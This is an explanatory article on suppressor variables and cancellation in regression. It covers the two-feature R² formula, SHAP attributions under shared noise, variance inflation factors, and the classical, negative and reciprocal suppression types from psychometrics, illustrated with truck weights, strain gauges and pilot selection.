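# Suppression and cancellation in regression: features that predict only in combination

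## Regression, explained variance and features that work only together

In statistics and machine learning, suppression and cancellation are situations in which several measurements together predict a quantity well, although some or all of them predict it badly alone. For example, a depot may want to know how much cargo each truck carries, using the truck's current weight and its empty weight. The fleet runs from vans to heavy lorries, so the empty weights differ by many tonnes, while the loads differ by a few hundred kilograms and are unrelated to the size of the truck. The current weight alone is then almost useless for predicting the cargo, because it mostly reflects the size of the truck, and the empty weight alone is entirely useless. But subtracting the empty weight from the current weight gives the exact weight of the cargo.

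### The tools of regression

Regression means predicting a number, the target $y$, from other numbers, the features $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_d$. Linear regression does this with a weighted sum:

$$\hat y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_dx_d$$

Fitting chooses the coefficients $b$ that minimize the sum of squared errors over the data. The error for a single case, $y - \hat y$, is its residual. Tree ensembles and neural networks replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but the residual is defined the same way.

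The usual measure of how closely one feature goes with the target is the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the fraction of the target's variance that a straight-line fit on that feature accounts for. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) point out in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that correlation detects only linear dependence. If $y = x^2$ and $x$ is spread evenly around zero, the correlation is zero even though $x$ determines $y$ completely. Marginal association is a broader term for any statistical relation, linear or not, between one feature and the target, ignoring all other features.

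Explained variance extends the squared correlation to any set of features and any shape of relation. Take a set $S$ of features. The best possible prediction from them, in squared error, is the average of $y$ among all cases that share the same values of those features, $E[y \mid x_S]$. The explained variance is the share of the target's variance that this prediction captures:

$$R^2(S) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[y \mid x_S]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

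An $R^2$ of 0 means the features do no better than always guessing the overall mean, and 1 means perfect prediction. Suppose the depot's empty weights have a standard deviation of 5 tonnes, its loads have a standard deviation of 0.5 tonnes, and both follow a bell curve. The weight on the scale then has a variance of 25 + 0.25. The cargo contributes only the 0.25, so the scale weight alone predicts the cargo with an $R^2$ of about 0.01. The empty weight alone has an $R^2$ of 0, and the two together have an $R^2$ of 1.

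$R^2$ in this sense is a property of the data, not of any model. A model fitted to a finite sample only approximates the best prediction, so an importance score computed from it can be inaccurate even when its definition is sound. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) split the total error in such a score into the error due to the fitted model and the error due to evaluating that model on limited data.

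A coefficient in a linear regression is the change in the prediction when one feature goes up by one unit *with the others held fixed*. A feature can therefore have a nonzero coefficient and no correlation with the outcome, as in an example from König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*. Students earn 4 exam points if they did their homework and 2 if they attended a review session, so $y = 4x_1 + 2x_2$, with each feature equal to 1 or 0. Half the students did the homework and half attended the session, but only a quarter of those who attended had done their homework, against three quarters of those who didn't attend. Attending adds 2 points, but attenders are 50 percentage points less likely to have the 4 homework points, which lowers their average by 2 points. Both groups therefore average 3 points, and attendance alone has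 an $R^2$ of 0 despite its coefficient of 2. Homework alone has an $R^2$ of 0.75, and the two features together have an $R^2$ of 1.

Cancellation occurs when contributions of opposite sign offset each other in a feature's marginal association, so the feature's effect appears only when the model also includes a second feature.

### Subtraction and interaction

Features can predict jointly what they do not predict singly by two quite different routes. One is subtraction, and the depot is an instance of it: $y = x_1 - x_2$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) has the general form in one line. If $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal of interest and $d$ a disturbance, then $s = x_1 - x_2$. The disturbance is shared noise: variation that has nothing to do with the target but enters both features. Here $x_2$ contains nothing else,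 and it earns its coefficient of −1 purely by cleaning up $x_1$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, a word that comes from psychological testing. (Wider definitions also count cases like the review session, where the feature has a real effect of its own.)

Features can also predict only in combination because they interact. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be +1 or −1, as in two independent coin tosses, and let $y = x_1 \cdot x_2$. Then $y$ is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they differ. Whichever value $x_1$ takes, $y$ is +1 half the time, so $x_1$ alone has an $R^2$ of 0. The same holds for $x_2$, but together they have an $R^2$ of 1. With the values relabelled, this is the function computer scientists call XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

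An interaction is a dependence on features that no sum of one-feature functions can reproduce. For any sum $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$, the outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same total as the outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because both totals equal $g_1(1) + g_1(-1) + g_2(1) + g_2(-1)$. For the product $x_1 x_2$, the totals are 2 and −2, so the product is an interaction.

Whether a product of two features can be predicted from either one alone depends on how the values are coded. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use such a product to argue that one-feature scores are not enough, but the claim fails for the example as printed, with values 0 and 1. The target is then 1 only when both features are 1, so it must be 0 whenever either feature is 0, and each feature alone explains a third of the variance. The argument holds with values of ±1. It also holds for some continuous features.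 Yasenov and Adams-Cohen multiply two independent, normally distributed variables, add noise, and find that neither variable has any predictive value alone.

Linear regression can use a difference between features because a difference is a weighted sum with one negative weight. It can't use the ±1 product unless someone adds $x_1 \cdot x_2$ as a feature, which Guyon and Elisseeff advise for anyone who suspects that features depend on each other. Their paper illustrates both cases for the related task of sorting cases into two classes. In one figure, a feature whose values overlap completely between the classes still improves the separation when combined with a useful feature. In the other, the points form four clusters at the corners of a square, and neither feature separates the classes alone, but the two together separate them easily. Their practical concern was that people with thousands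 of candidate features often score each one separately and drop the low scorers before fitting a model, which discards the features that are useful only in combination.

Synergy is a convenient word for predictive power that a set of features has but none of them has alone, whatever mechanism produces it.

### Attribution and the Shapley value

An attribution is a score for each feature, meant to show which features are responsible for a model's good predictions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes global attributions, which describe the whole model, from local ones, which describe a single prediction. In a linear model, the coefficient $b_i$ is the obvious global attribution, and $b_i$ times the feature's deviation from its average is a natural local one.

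An additive explanation is a local attribution whose scores add up to the prediction:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\phi_0$ is a starting value, typically the average prediction, and each $\phi_i$ is one feature's score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that six existing methods had this form. They proved that only one choice of scores meets three requirements they thought reasonable. One of these is that a feature's score must not fall when the model changes to rely on it more. Their method, SHAP, takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work.

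Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on who turns up for work. Write $v(S)$ for the profit when the group $S$ is present. The share of employee $i$, out of $d$ employees, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all groups that do not include $i$. The bracket is the extra profit when $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly this group is already there when $i$ arrives, if everyone arrives in random order. So the Shapley value is the average profit that $i$ adds on arrival, over all possible orders. With two players there are only two orders, so the formula reduces to half of what $i$ achieves alone plus half of what $i$ adds when joining the other player.

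The profit can be replaced by any quantity that has a value for every subset. If we use $R^2$, the Shapley values divide the explained variance among the features. The table compares them with two simpler measures for the examples so far. The first is the $R^2$ of the feature alone. The second, the leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) score, is the drop in $R^2$ when the feature is left out and the best prediction from the remaining one is used instead.

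| Target | Feature | $R^2$ alone | $R^2$ lost if left out | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | weight on the scale | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cargo | empty weight | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Exam points | homework | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Exam points | review session | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Product of two ±1 features | either one | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In every row, the loss is larger than the feature's $R^2$ alone. Features that duplicate each other show the reverse pattern, since either can replace the other and leaving one out lowers $R^2$ only slightly. With two features, the Shapley share is halfway between the two measures, and you can't tell from the share alone which pattern produced it.

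### Filling in the missing features

To explain a single prediction, $v(S)$ has to be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are available. Most models cannot run with gaps in their input, so the software fills the gaps with plausible values, many times over, and averages the outputs. There are two common ways to choose those values:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\quad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

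The symbol $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. The marginal version draws their values from their overall distribution. The conditional version draws them from their distribution among cases that share the known values of the features in $S$. The two versions agree if the features are independent.

When features share noise, marginal and conditional SHAP values can differ greatly. Suppose the depot's trucks weigh 12 tonnes empty and carry 2 tonnes of cargo on average, and one truck weighs 20 tonnes empty and 22.5 tonnes on the scale. The model subtracts the empty weight from the scale weight and predicts 2.5 tonnes of cargo, which is 0.5 tonnes above average. Marginal SHAP attributes +8.5 to the scale weight and −8 to the empty weight, while conditional SHAP attributes +0.29 and +0.21. Both pairs add up to 0.5, but the empty weight's attribution is negative under marginal SHAP and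 positive under conditional SHAP, where it is also nearly 40 times smaller in magnitude.

The marginal numbers are large because the marginal version varies each weight independently of the other. Some of the resulting trucks are impossible. For example, a scale reading of 22.5 tonnes with an empty weight of 24 tonnes implies negative cargo. The conditional version uses only trucks that could exist. In that version, knowing the empty weight alone doesn't change the expected cargo, and knowing the scale reading alone changes it by less than a tenth of a tonne. Nearly all of the half-tonne change appears only once both weights are known, so the two features split it almost evenly.

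The conditional version has its own oddity, since it can credit a feature that isn't in the model. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that does not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still rate the index as highly important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. According to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), marginal sampling describes how the model responds when a feature changes, while conditional sampling describes effects within the data distribution. On California house prices, switching between the two changed the order of the features considerably, with a rank agreement of only 0.47 to 0.58, where 1 means identical order.

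Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and then approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that features are independent. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of the widely used implementations default to the marginal version. A SHAP chart made with the default settings of standard software would therefore show +8.5 and −8 for the depot.

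Interactions pose a separate difficulty for any additive explanation, because it has no term for them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, calculate that the Shapley values for the product $x_1 \cdot x_2$ at the point (1, 1), measured from a reference point of (0, 0), are ½ and ½. A model that averages the two features gets the same values at that point, even though each feature contributes half by itself in that model and neither contributes anything without the other in the product.

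### How people read the scores

This does harm mainly because most readers take an importance score to describe a feature by itself, rather than in combination with all the others. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or of LIME, an older method that fits a small linear model around one prediction. Of these papers, 97.8 percent interpreted the scores as the strength of individual features, which is defensible as long as the claim concerns the model. But 42.5 percent also treated the scores as evidence about the world, such as which product features customers prefer or what drives guests' satisfaction. In leading journals the figure was 16.1 percent. When Wang and colleagues tested the practice on simulated data with known answers, correlation between features was the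 main reason the scores were wrong.

Haufe and colleagues describe how the mistake could happen in a clinic. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age in healthy people too, so a good model uses age to correct the reading, and age gets a substantial score. A doctor who reads the chart as a list of risk factors will wrongly conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease.

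## Two sensors with the same drift

In the depot and the clinic, one feature carries the signal and another only corrects it. The arithmetic is easier to follow when the two features are mirror images of each other. To measure how far a beam bends, engineers can glue one strain gauge to its top and another to its bottom. Bending stretches one gauge and compresses the other, so the readings move in opposite directions, whereas a change in temperature shifts both readings the same way. Write $s$ for the bending and $d$ for the temperature drift. A simple model of the readings is

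$$x_1 = d + \tfrac{s}{2} \qquad x_2 = d - \tfrac{s}{2} \qquad y = s$$

Suppose $s$ and $d$ are independent and have mean zero, and that $s$ has variance 1 and $d$ has variance 25.

Each reading then has a variance of 25.25, of which the signal contributes only 0.25. The correlation with the target is 0.0995 for sensor 1 and −0.0995 for sensor 2, so either sensor alone has an $R^2$ of 0.0099. Together they have an $R^2$ of 1, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$ whatever the drift is, even though they correlate with each other at 0.98 and look like duplicates.

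A regression on both sensors has coefficients of +1 for sensor 1 and −1 for sensor 2, while a regression on sensor 1 alone has a coefficient of only 0.02. When sensor 1 reads one unit higher, sensor 2 reads 0.98 units higher on average. In the regression on both sensors, the sensor 1 term then adds 1 to the predicted target and the sensor 2 term subtracts 0.98 on average. These contributions nearly cancel, leaving the 0.02 found with sensor 1 alone.

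### The formula for two features

The three correlations are enough to calculate the joint $R^2$. Rescale the features and the target so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the features' correlations with the target and $r_{12}$ for their correlation with each other. At the least-squares solution the residual is uncorrelated with both features, since otherwise a small change to a coefficient would reduce the error. That condition gives two equations:

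$$\beta_1 + r_{12}\beta_2 = r_1 \qquad\quad r_{12}\beta_1 + \beta_2 = r_2$$

Their solution is

$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_1 - r_{12}r_2}{1 - r_{12}^2} \qquad\quad \beta_2 = \frac{r_2 - r_{12}r_1}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

The residual is also uncorrelated with the prediction, so the variance of the prediction equals its covariance with the target, which is $\beta_1 r_1 + \beta_2 r_2$. Substituting the two coefficients gives

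$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

For the sensors, the numerator and the denominator are both 0.0392, so $R^2 = 1$. This depends on their correlations with the target having opposite signs. If both correlations were +0.0995, the last term of the numerator would be subtracted instead of added, and the joint $R^2$ would be 0.01, hardly more than for one sensor.

Hamilton (1987), in *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant*, reaches the same formula through a sequence of simple regressions, which shows more clearly where the extra accuracy comes from. Sensor 1 alone explains 0.0099 of the target's variance. Regressing sensor 2 on sensor 1 leaves the residual $0.02d - 0.99s$. The high correlation between the sensors allows this regression to remove nearly all the drift, which sensor 1 predicts well. As a result, 99 percent of the residual's variance comes from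 the signal, and the residual explains the other 0.9901 of the target's variance.

Geometrically, each variable can be treated as an arrow with one coordinate per row of data, measured from the variable's mean. The correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The sensors' arrows are 11 degrees apart, and the target's arrow is nearly perpendicular to both, at 84 degrees to one and 96 degrees to the other. But all three arrows lie in one plane, and because the sensors' arrows point in different directions, a weighted sum of them can produce any arrow in that plane, including the target's.

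### When the joint effect exceeds the sum of the parts

If two features are uncorrelated, their joint $R^2$ is simply $r_1^2 + r_2^2$. Hamilton wrote his article partly because an introductory textbook stated that correlation between the features can only lower this total. The formula shows otherwise. Multiply out $R^2 > r_1^2 + r_2^2$ and rearrange, and the condition becomes

$$r_{12}\left(r_{12} - \frac{2r_1r_2}{r_1^2 + r_2^2}\right) > 0$$

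For two features that correlate positively with each other, the condition always holds if their correlations with the target have opposite signs, because the fraction is then negative. It never holds if those correlations are equal, because the fraction is then 1. If they have the same sign but different sizes, $r_{12}$ has to exceed the fraction. Currie and Korabinski named the phenomenon enhancement in 1984, according to Shieh (2001) in *The Inequality Between the Coefficient of Determination and the Sum of Squared…*.

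Shieh also calculates how large the effect can get. For a given $r_{12}$, the ratio of $R^2$ to $r_1^2 + r_2^2$ is at most $1/(1 - |r_{12}|)$. When the features are positively correlated, the ratio reaches this maximum if their correlations with the target are equal in size and opposite in sign. The two sensors meet this condition, and their ratio is 50.5.

In Hamilton's own example, which has 15 rows of constructed data, one feature has a correlation of zero with the target, the other has an $R^2$ of 0.19, and together they predict the target perfectly. Milder cases are easier to find. He cites one from the handbook of the statistics program Minitab, in which two features have an $R^2$ of 0.27 and 0.08 separately and 0.47 together.

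A coefficient can grow when another feature enters the model even if there is no enhancement. *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?* (Allison, 2022) gives an example with three positive correlations, $r_1 = 0.40$, $r_2 = 0.20$ and $r_{12} = 0.60$. Adding the second feature raises the first coefficient from 0.40 to 0.44, and the second feature's own coefficient is −0.06. But the joint $R^2$ is 0.16, which is less than 0.20, the sum of the features' separate $R^2$ values.

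Enhancement in a sample is also weak evidence of a real effect. Shieh shows that when two correlated features have no relation to the target, the sample $R^2$ still exceeds the sum of their individual $R^2$ values half the time. In an example from O'Neill (2021), *Multiple Linear Regression and Correlation*, four features of 53 small American cities have a joint $R^2$ of 0.144 for predicting the death rate, while their individual $R^2$ values sum to 0.132. The regression is not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so the small excess could easily be chance.

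O'Neill's more useful contribution is to split the two-feature formula into a part for the difference of the standardized features and a part for their sum:

$$R^2 = \frac{(r_1 - r_2)^2}{2(1 - r_{12})} + \frac{(r_1 + r_2)^2}{2(1 + r_{12})}$$

For the sensors, the first part is 1 and the second is 0. The difference accounts for only 1 percent of the total variance of the two standardized readings, so it is the part most likely to be lost when someone compresses the data. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, finds the directions in which the features vary most, and users commonly discard the rest. With the sensors, they would keep the drift and discard the signal. Waller (2011), in *The Geometry of Enhancement in Multiple Regression*, proves more generally that, for any number of features, enhancement is greatest when the coefficients point in the direction of least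 variance.

Sources of data can be more useful together for reasons other than shared noise, even in a linear model. In *Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition*, Huang, Srivastava and Wang (2026) model two sources, such as images and text, as noisy mixtures of common and separate influences. They find three mechanisms. Combining the sources can cancel noise they share, as it does with the sensors; average out the separate noise in a signal that both carry; or bring together signals that each appear in only one source.

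### A linear model needs a trace of signal

Each sensor is almost useless alone, but the "almost" is essential. For any number of features, let $c$ be the list of their covariances with the target and $\Sigma$ the matrix of their covariances with each other. The regression coefficients and the explained variance of the linear model are

$$\beta = \Sigma^{-1}c \qquad\quad R^2 = \frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

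If every entry of $c$ is exactly zero, then $\beta$ is zero too, and the model predicts the average for every case. It makes no difference how the features correlate with each other, or how many there are. The same conclusion follows without matrices, because the covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d,\; y) = w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, y) + \dots + w_d\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_d, y)$$

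If every covariance on the right is zero, no weighted sum of the features correlates with the target. A feature with zero covariance, like the empty weight at the depot, can help only when it is combined with a feature whose covariance is not zero.

The trace can be extremely small, though. Shieh's maximum implies that two features can predict perfectly only if $r_1^2 + r_2^2$ is at least $1 - |r_{12}|$, and the sensors meet this minimum exactly. If the variance of the drift rises from 25 to 2,500, each sensor's own $R^2$ falls to 0.0001 while the joint $R^2$ stays at 1. The proof is therefore little help to anyone who screens features one at a time. A sample correlation of 0.0995 needs nearly 400 rows to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and a correlation of 0.01 needs about 38,000, but three rows are normally enough to determine the exact coefficients of the two-sensor model.

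An interaction can predict the target even when neither feature predicts it alone. *Synergy, suppression and immorality* (Whittaker, Martin and Xiang, 2015) describes three binary variables in which every pair is independent but any two together help to predict the third. For one value of the example's free parameter, the target is 1 with a probability of 0.8 when the two features agree and 0.2 when they differ, which is a noisy version of the ±1 product. Neither feature covaries with the target, so a linear regression has an $R^2$ of 0, while the best possible prediction has an $R^2$ of 0.36.

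If the features and the target are jointly normal, the best prediction is linear. Zero covariance between the target and every feature then rules out any joint effect, so a more flexible model won't improve the prediction.

### Noise, gain errors and a missing sensor

The perfect score depends on the drift being identical in both readings. Real sensors also have noise of their own. Add independent noise of variance $v$ to each reading, and the difference becomes the signal plus two noise terms, with a total variance of $1 + 2v$. The explained variance is then

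$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + 2v}$$

No other weighted sum does better, because the sum of the two readings is uncorrelated with both the target and the difference.

Noise with a variance of 0.5 makes up only 2 percent of the variance of each reading, yet it cuts the joint $R^2$ from 1 to 0.5. Each sensor's own $R^2$ stays at about 0.01, and the correlation between the sensors falls only from 0.98 to 0.96. Reaching a joint $R^2$ of 0.5 requires refitting the model, which shrinks the coefficients from +1 and −1 to +0.5 and −0.5. Without refitting, the model would have an error variance of 1, the same as always guessing the average.

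More drift, by contrast, does no harm. The subtraction removes a drift of any size, provided that both sensors respond to it equally.

A gain error breaks that condition. Suppose sensor 2 starts to read 10 percent too high after the model is fitted. The model now computes $x_1 - 1.1x_2$, which equals $s - 0.1x_2$, so the prediction is off by a tenth of $x_2$, including its drift. The added error variance is 0.01 × 25.25, or about 0.25, a quarter of the variance of the target. At a gain error of 20 percent, the model is slightly worse than guessing the average. The same error would barely affect a model that used only sensor 2, but that model would have had little accuracy to begin with. Refitting on readings with the faulty gain restores an $R^2$ of 1, because the regression shrinks the coefficient for sensor 2.

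The effect of losing a sensor depends on how it is removed. Researchers often measure a feature's importance by ablation, which means replacing the feature with its average in a fitted model and recording how much the error grows. Sensor 2 averages zero, so ablating it leaves a model that predicts $x_1$. The error is then $d - s/2$, with a variance of 25.25. Shuffling sensor 2's readings among the rows, another popular test, doubles this variance because it also brings in the drift of unrelated rows.

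| What happens to the fitted model $x_1 - x_2$ | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Sensor 2 reads 10% too high | 0.25 |
| Someone drops sensor 2 and refits the model on sensor 1 | 0.99 |
| The average replaces sensor 2 | 25.25 |
| Shuffled readings replace sensor 2 | 50.5 |
| *For comparison: always guessing the average of the target* | *1* |

The ablated model is 25 times worse than having no sensors at all. Sensor 1's coefficient of 1 makes sense only alongside sensor 2's coefficient of −1. Without sensor 2, the whole drift enters the prediction, so the ablation score mostly measures the size of the drift, which has nothing to do with the target. If the drift's variance were 100 instead of 25, ablation would give an error variance of 100.25, but the error after refitting would still be just under 1. Ablation measures how badly this particular model fails when sensor 2 goes dead,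 which someone designing an alarm system may well need to know. But it is a poor guide to how much information the data lose without sensor 2, which refitting measures.

### The variance inflation factor

Many analysts would never get as far as the difference, because they would remove one sensor before fitting anything. The usual reason is a high variance inflation factor (VIF). For feature $i$ it is

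$$\mathrm{VIF}_i = \frac{1}{1 - R_i^2}$$

where $R_i^2$ is the explained variance when a linear regression predicts feature $i$ from the other features. With two features this is just $r_{12}^2$, and for the sensors the VIF is 25.5. Common rules of thumb treat a value above 4 or 10 as a sign of serious trouble.

The factor describes how precisely a sample pins down a coefficient. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, writes the sampling variance of a coefficient as

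$$\mathrm{Var}(b_i) = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sum x_i^2} \times \mathrm{VIF}_i$$

Here $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the residual variance, and $\sum x_i^2$ is the sum of the squared deviations of feature $i$ from its mean, which grows with the number of rows. A VIF of 25.5 means the coefficient has 25.5 times the sampling variance it would have if the features were uncorrelated and everything else stayed the same. But the residual variance does not stay the same. With noiseless sensors it is zero, so the formula multiplies 25.5 by zero, and the coefficients are exact.

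Adding noise of variance 0.5 to each sensor lowers the VIF from 25.5 to 13, which is still above the stricter threshold for alarm. Yet in a sample of 100 rows, the coefficients of +0.5 and −0.5 would have standard errors of about 0.05, which puts them about ten standard errors from zero. The noise also halves the joint $R^2$, so the lower VIF does not mean that the sensors predict better.

O'Brien makes the same point with hypothetical regressions. In one, with a VIF of 1.25, an $R^2$ of 0.40 and 100 rows, a coefficient is three standard errors from zero. In another, the VIF is 40, but with an $R^2$ of 0.95 and 1,585 rows, the corresponding coefficient is more than seven standard errors from zero. He concludes that a VIF of 10, 20 or 40 does not by itself discredit a result. The standard errors already include the effect of the correlation, so penalizing a result for its VIF counts the correlation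 twice.

The usual remedies for a high VIF can do much more harm than the high VIF itself. Dropping either sensor lowers the $R^2$ from 1 to 0.01. Researchers also combine correlated features into a single index, which O'Brien notes is sensible for two school tests that measure the same ability. But the average of the two sensors is exactly the drift $d$, so it contains none of the signal.

For prediction alone, a high VIF often doesn't matter. *Applied Linear Statistical Models* (quoted on the website Statistics By Jim) says that correlated features generally don't prevent a good fit or spoil predictions for new cases. This holds as long as the new cases follow the same pattern as the old ones. When they don't, predictions can be badly wrong, as with the gain error.

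The stronger objection is to reading the coefficients as effects. Kalnins (2018), in *Multicollinearity*, found 64 recent articles in one management journal that reported large coefficients of opposite sign for correlated features. He argues that such pairs may be false positives, which can arise when the features are correlated through an unobserved common factor. The two-feature formula shows how. Suppose two features correlate at 0.98 and have no effect on the outcome, but correlate with it at 0.03 and 0.01 because of something the regression omits. Their standardized coefficients are 0.51 and −0.49, and with 1,000 rows each is about three standard errors from zero. The association is real, since the features jointly predict about 1 percent of the variance, but neither feature raises or lowers the outcome.

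Kalnins suggests suspicion when the features correlate at about 0.3 or more, their coefficients have opposite signs, and one coefficient has the opposite sign from that feature's own correlation with the outcome. (If the features are negatively correlated, the second condition is that their coefficients have the same sign.) The invented example meets all three conditions, since the second feature has a correlation of 0.01 with the outcome and a coefficient of −0.49. The sensors meet only two, because each sensor's coefficient has the same sign as its correlation with the target. That is reassuring, but a rule based on signs can't establish that a difference is meaningful, and for the strain gauges we know that from the physics.

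The VIF doesn't help distinguish the two situations because it is calculated without the outcome. *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (Kalnins and Praitis Hill, 2024) confirms O'Brien's finding that very high values can be harmless, but only if the regression is correctly specified, with no relevant feature missing. Their earlier article, *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2023), shows that coefficients can be biased even when the VIF is low, because leaving out a relevant feature biases them and also lowers the VIF. A more useful precaution is to always report the regression both with and without the correlated feature, as *When does multicollinearity bias coefficients and cause type 1 errors?* recommends. For sensor 1, that would mean reporting a coefficient of 0.02 alongside one of 1.

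## Pilot selection and personality tests

The word "suppressor" comes from the American psychologist Paul Horst, whose best-known example is the selection of military pilots during the Second World War. Written tests of mechanical and spatial ability predicted how well candidates would do in flight training. A verbal test predicted almost nothing by itself, but adding it improved the prediction from the other tests. Candidates who read well scored higher on the written tests than their mechanical or spatial ability alone would have produced, but reading well did not help them fly. The verbal score therefore had a negative coefficient, which removed this advantage.

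The pilot story comes from Horst's 1966 textbook, *Psychological Measurement and Prediction*. Authors often credit it to his 1941 monograph, *The Prediction of Personal Adjustment*, as Muniz (2019) does in *Statistical Evaluation of Tests for Suppression As a Case of Inconsistent Mediation*. The monograph does contain the general idea, which *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010) summarizes. Horst used the name "suppression variables" for features that correlate negligibly with the target but substantially with the features that predict it. He expected suppression variables to have negative coefficients. Mendershausen had described such features in 1939 as "clearing variates".

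Muniz gives the direction of the effect in the pilot data but no coefficients. An invented example in Nickerson and Brown (2019), *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, shows the same pattern. Suppose the mechanical test correlates at 0.44 with flying success and at 0.60 with the verbal test, and the verbal test has no correlation with success. The standardized coefficients are 0.69 for the mechanical test and −0.41 for the verbal test. Take two candidates who both score one standard deviation above average on the mechanical test. The model predicts success 0.69 standard deviations above average for the one with an average verbal score, but only 0.28 for the one whose verbal score is also one standard deviation above average.

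Verbal skill accounts for 0.60², or 36 percent, of the variance of the mechanical score, and this share is unrelated to flying. Removing it leaves 64 percent of the variance and keeps everything in the score that predicts flying, so $R^2$ rises from 0.19 to 0.19/0.64, or 0.30.

### Classical, negative and reciprocal suppression

Psychologists now call Horst's type "classical suppression". Lubin described a second type, negative (or net) suppression, in 1957, and Conger described a third, reciprocal (or cooperative) suppression, in 1974. Nickerson and Brown illustrate all three by changing only $r_2$, the second feature's correlation with the target. In every row of the table, the first feature correlates at 0.44 with the target and the two features correlate at 0.60 with each other. The last two columns follow from the formula for two features.

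| Type | $r_2$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | $r_1^2 + r_2^2$ | Joint $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy (no suppression) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Negative | 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Classical | 0 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Reciprocal | −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

If the second feature were related to the target only through its resemblance to the first, its correlation with the target would be 0.60 × 0.44, or 0.26. If the actual correlation is 0.33, the second feature keeps a positive coefficient because 0.33 is above that value. If it is only 0.10, the coefficient is negative. Among people with the same score on the first feature, those who score higher on the second tend to have a *lower* value of the target, even though the second feature's own correlation with the target is positive. This is called negative suppression, and it is the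 only type of suppression in which a coefficient has the opposite sign from the feature's correlation with the target.

In reciprocal suppression, each feature removes noise from the other, as with the two strain gauges. Pandey and Elliott describe it as two features that both correlate positively with the target and negatively with each other. This is the same relationship as in the gauges, with one feature scored in reverse.

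The types depend only on the correlations, not on why a feature helps, so the review session would count as a classical suppressor even though it does affect exam points.

Negative suppression also occurs with yes-or-no data, where statisticians call it Simpson's paradox. Nickerson and Brown use a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78 percent of cases and a keyhole procedure in 83 percent. But open surgery did better for both large stones (73 against 69 percent) and small ones (93 against 87 percent). Small stones are easier to treat, and they made up 270 of the 350 keyhole cases but only 87 of the 350 open operations. In a regression of success on the procedure alone, the keyhole procedure has a standardized coefficient of +0.06, which changes to −0.07 when stone size is included.

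Nickerson and Brown treat the paradox and negative suppression as equivalent. The paradox implies the change of sign, but the sign can also change without the paradox. The coefficient averages over the two stone sizes, so it could change sign if the keyhole procedure were much worse for one size and slightly better for the other.

### Conger, Velicer, and Tzelgov and Henik

Researchers also disagree about what counts as suppression. Conger defines a suppressor as a feature that increases another feature's coefficient when included, regardless of the suppressor's own coefficient.

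In 1978, Velicer proposed a different criterion based on the semipartial correlation, which is the correlation between the target and what remains of a feature after regressing it on the other features. Its square is the amount the feature adds to $R^2$. By his criterion, suppression occurs when a feature adds more to $R^2$ than it explains alone. With two features, this is the same as enhancement, where the joint $R^2$ exceeds the sum of their separate $R^2$ values.

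The two definitions agree on every row of the table, but they can disagree about milder cases of negative suppression. Suppose all three correlations are positive, and let $q$ be the smaller correlation with the target divided by the larger. The conditions are

$$\text{Conger: } r_{12} > q \qquad\quad \text{Velicer: } r_{12} > \frac{2q}{1+q^2}$$

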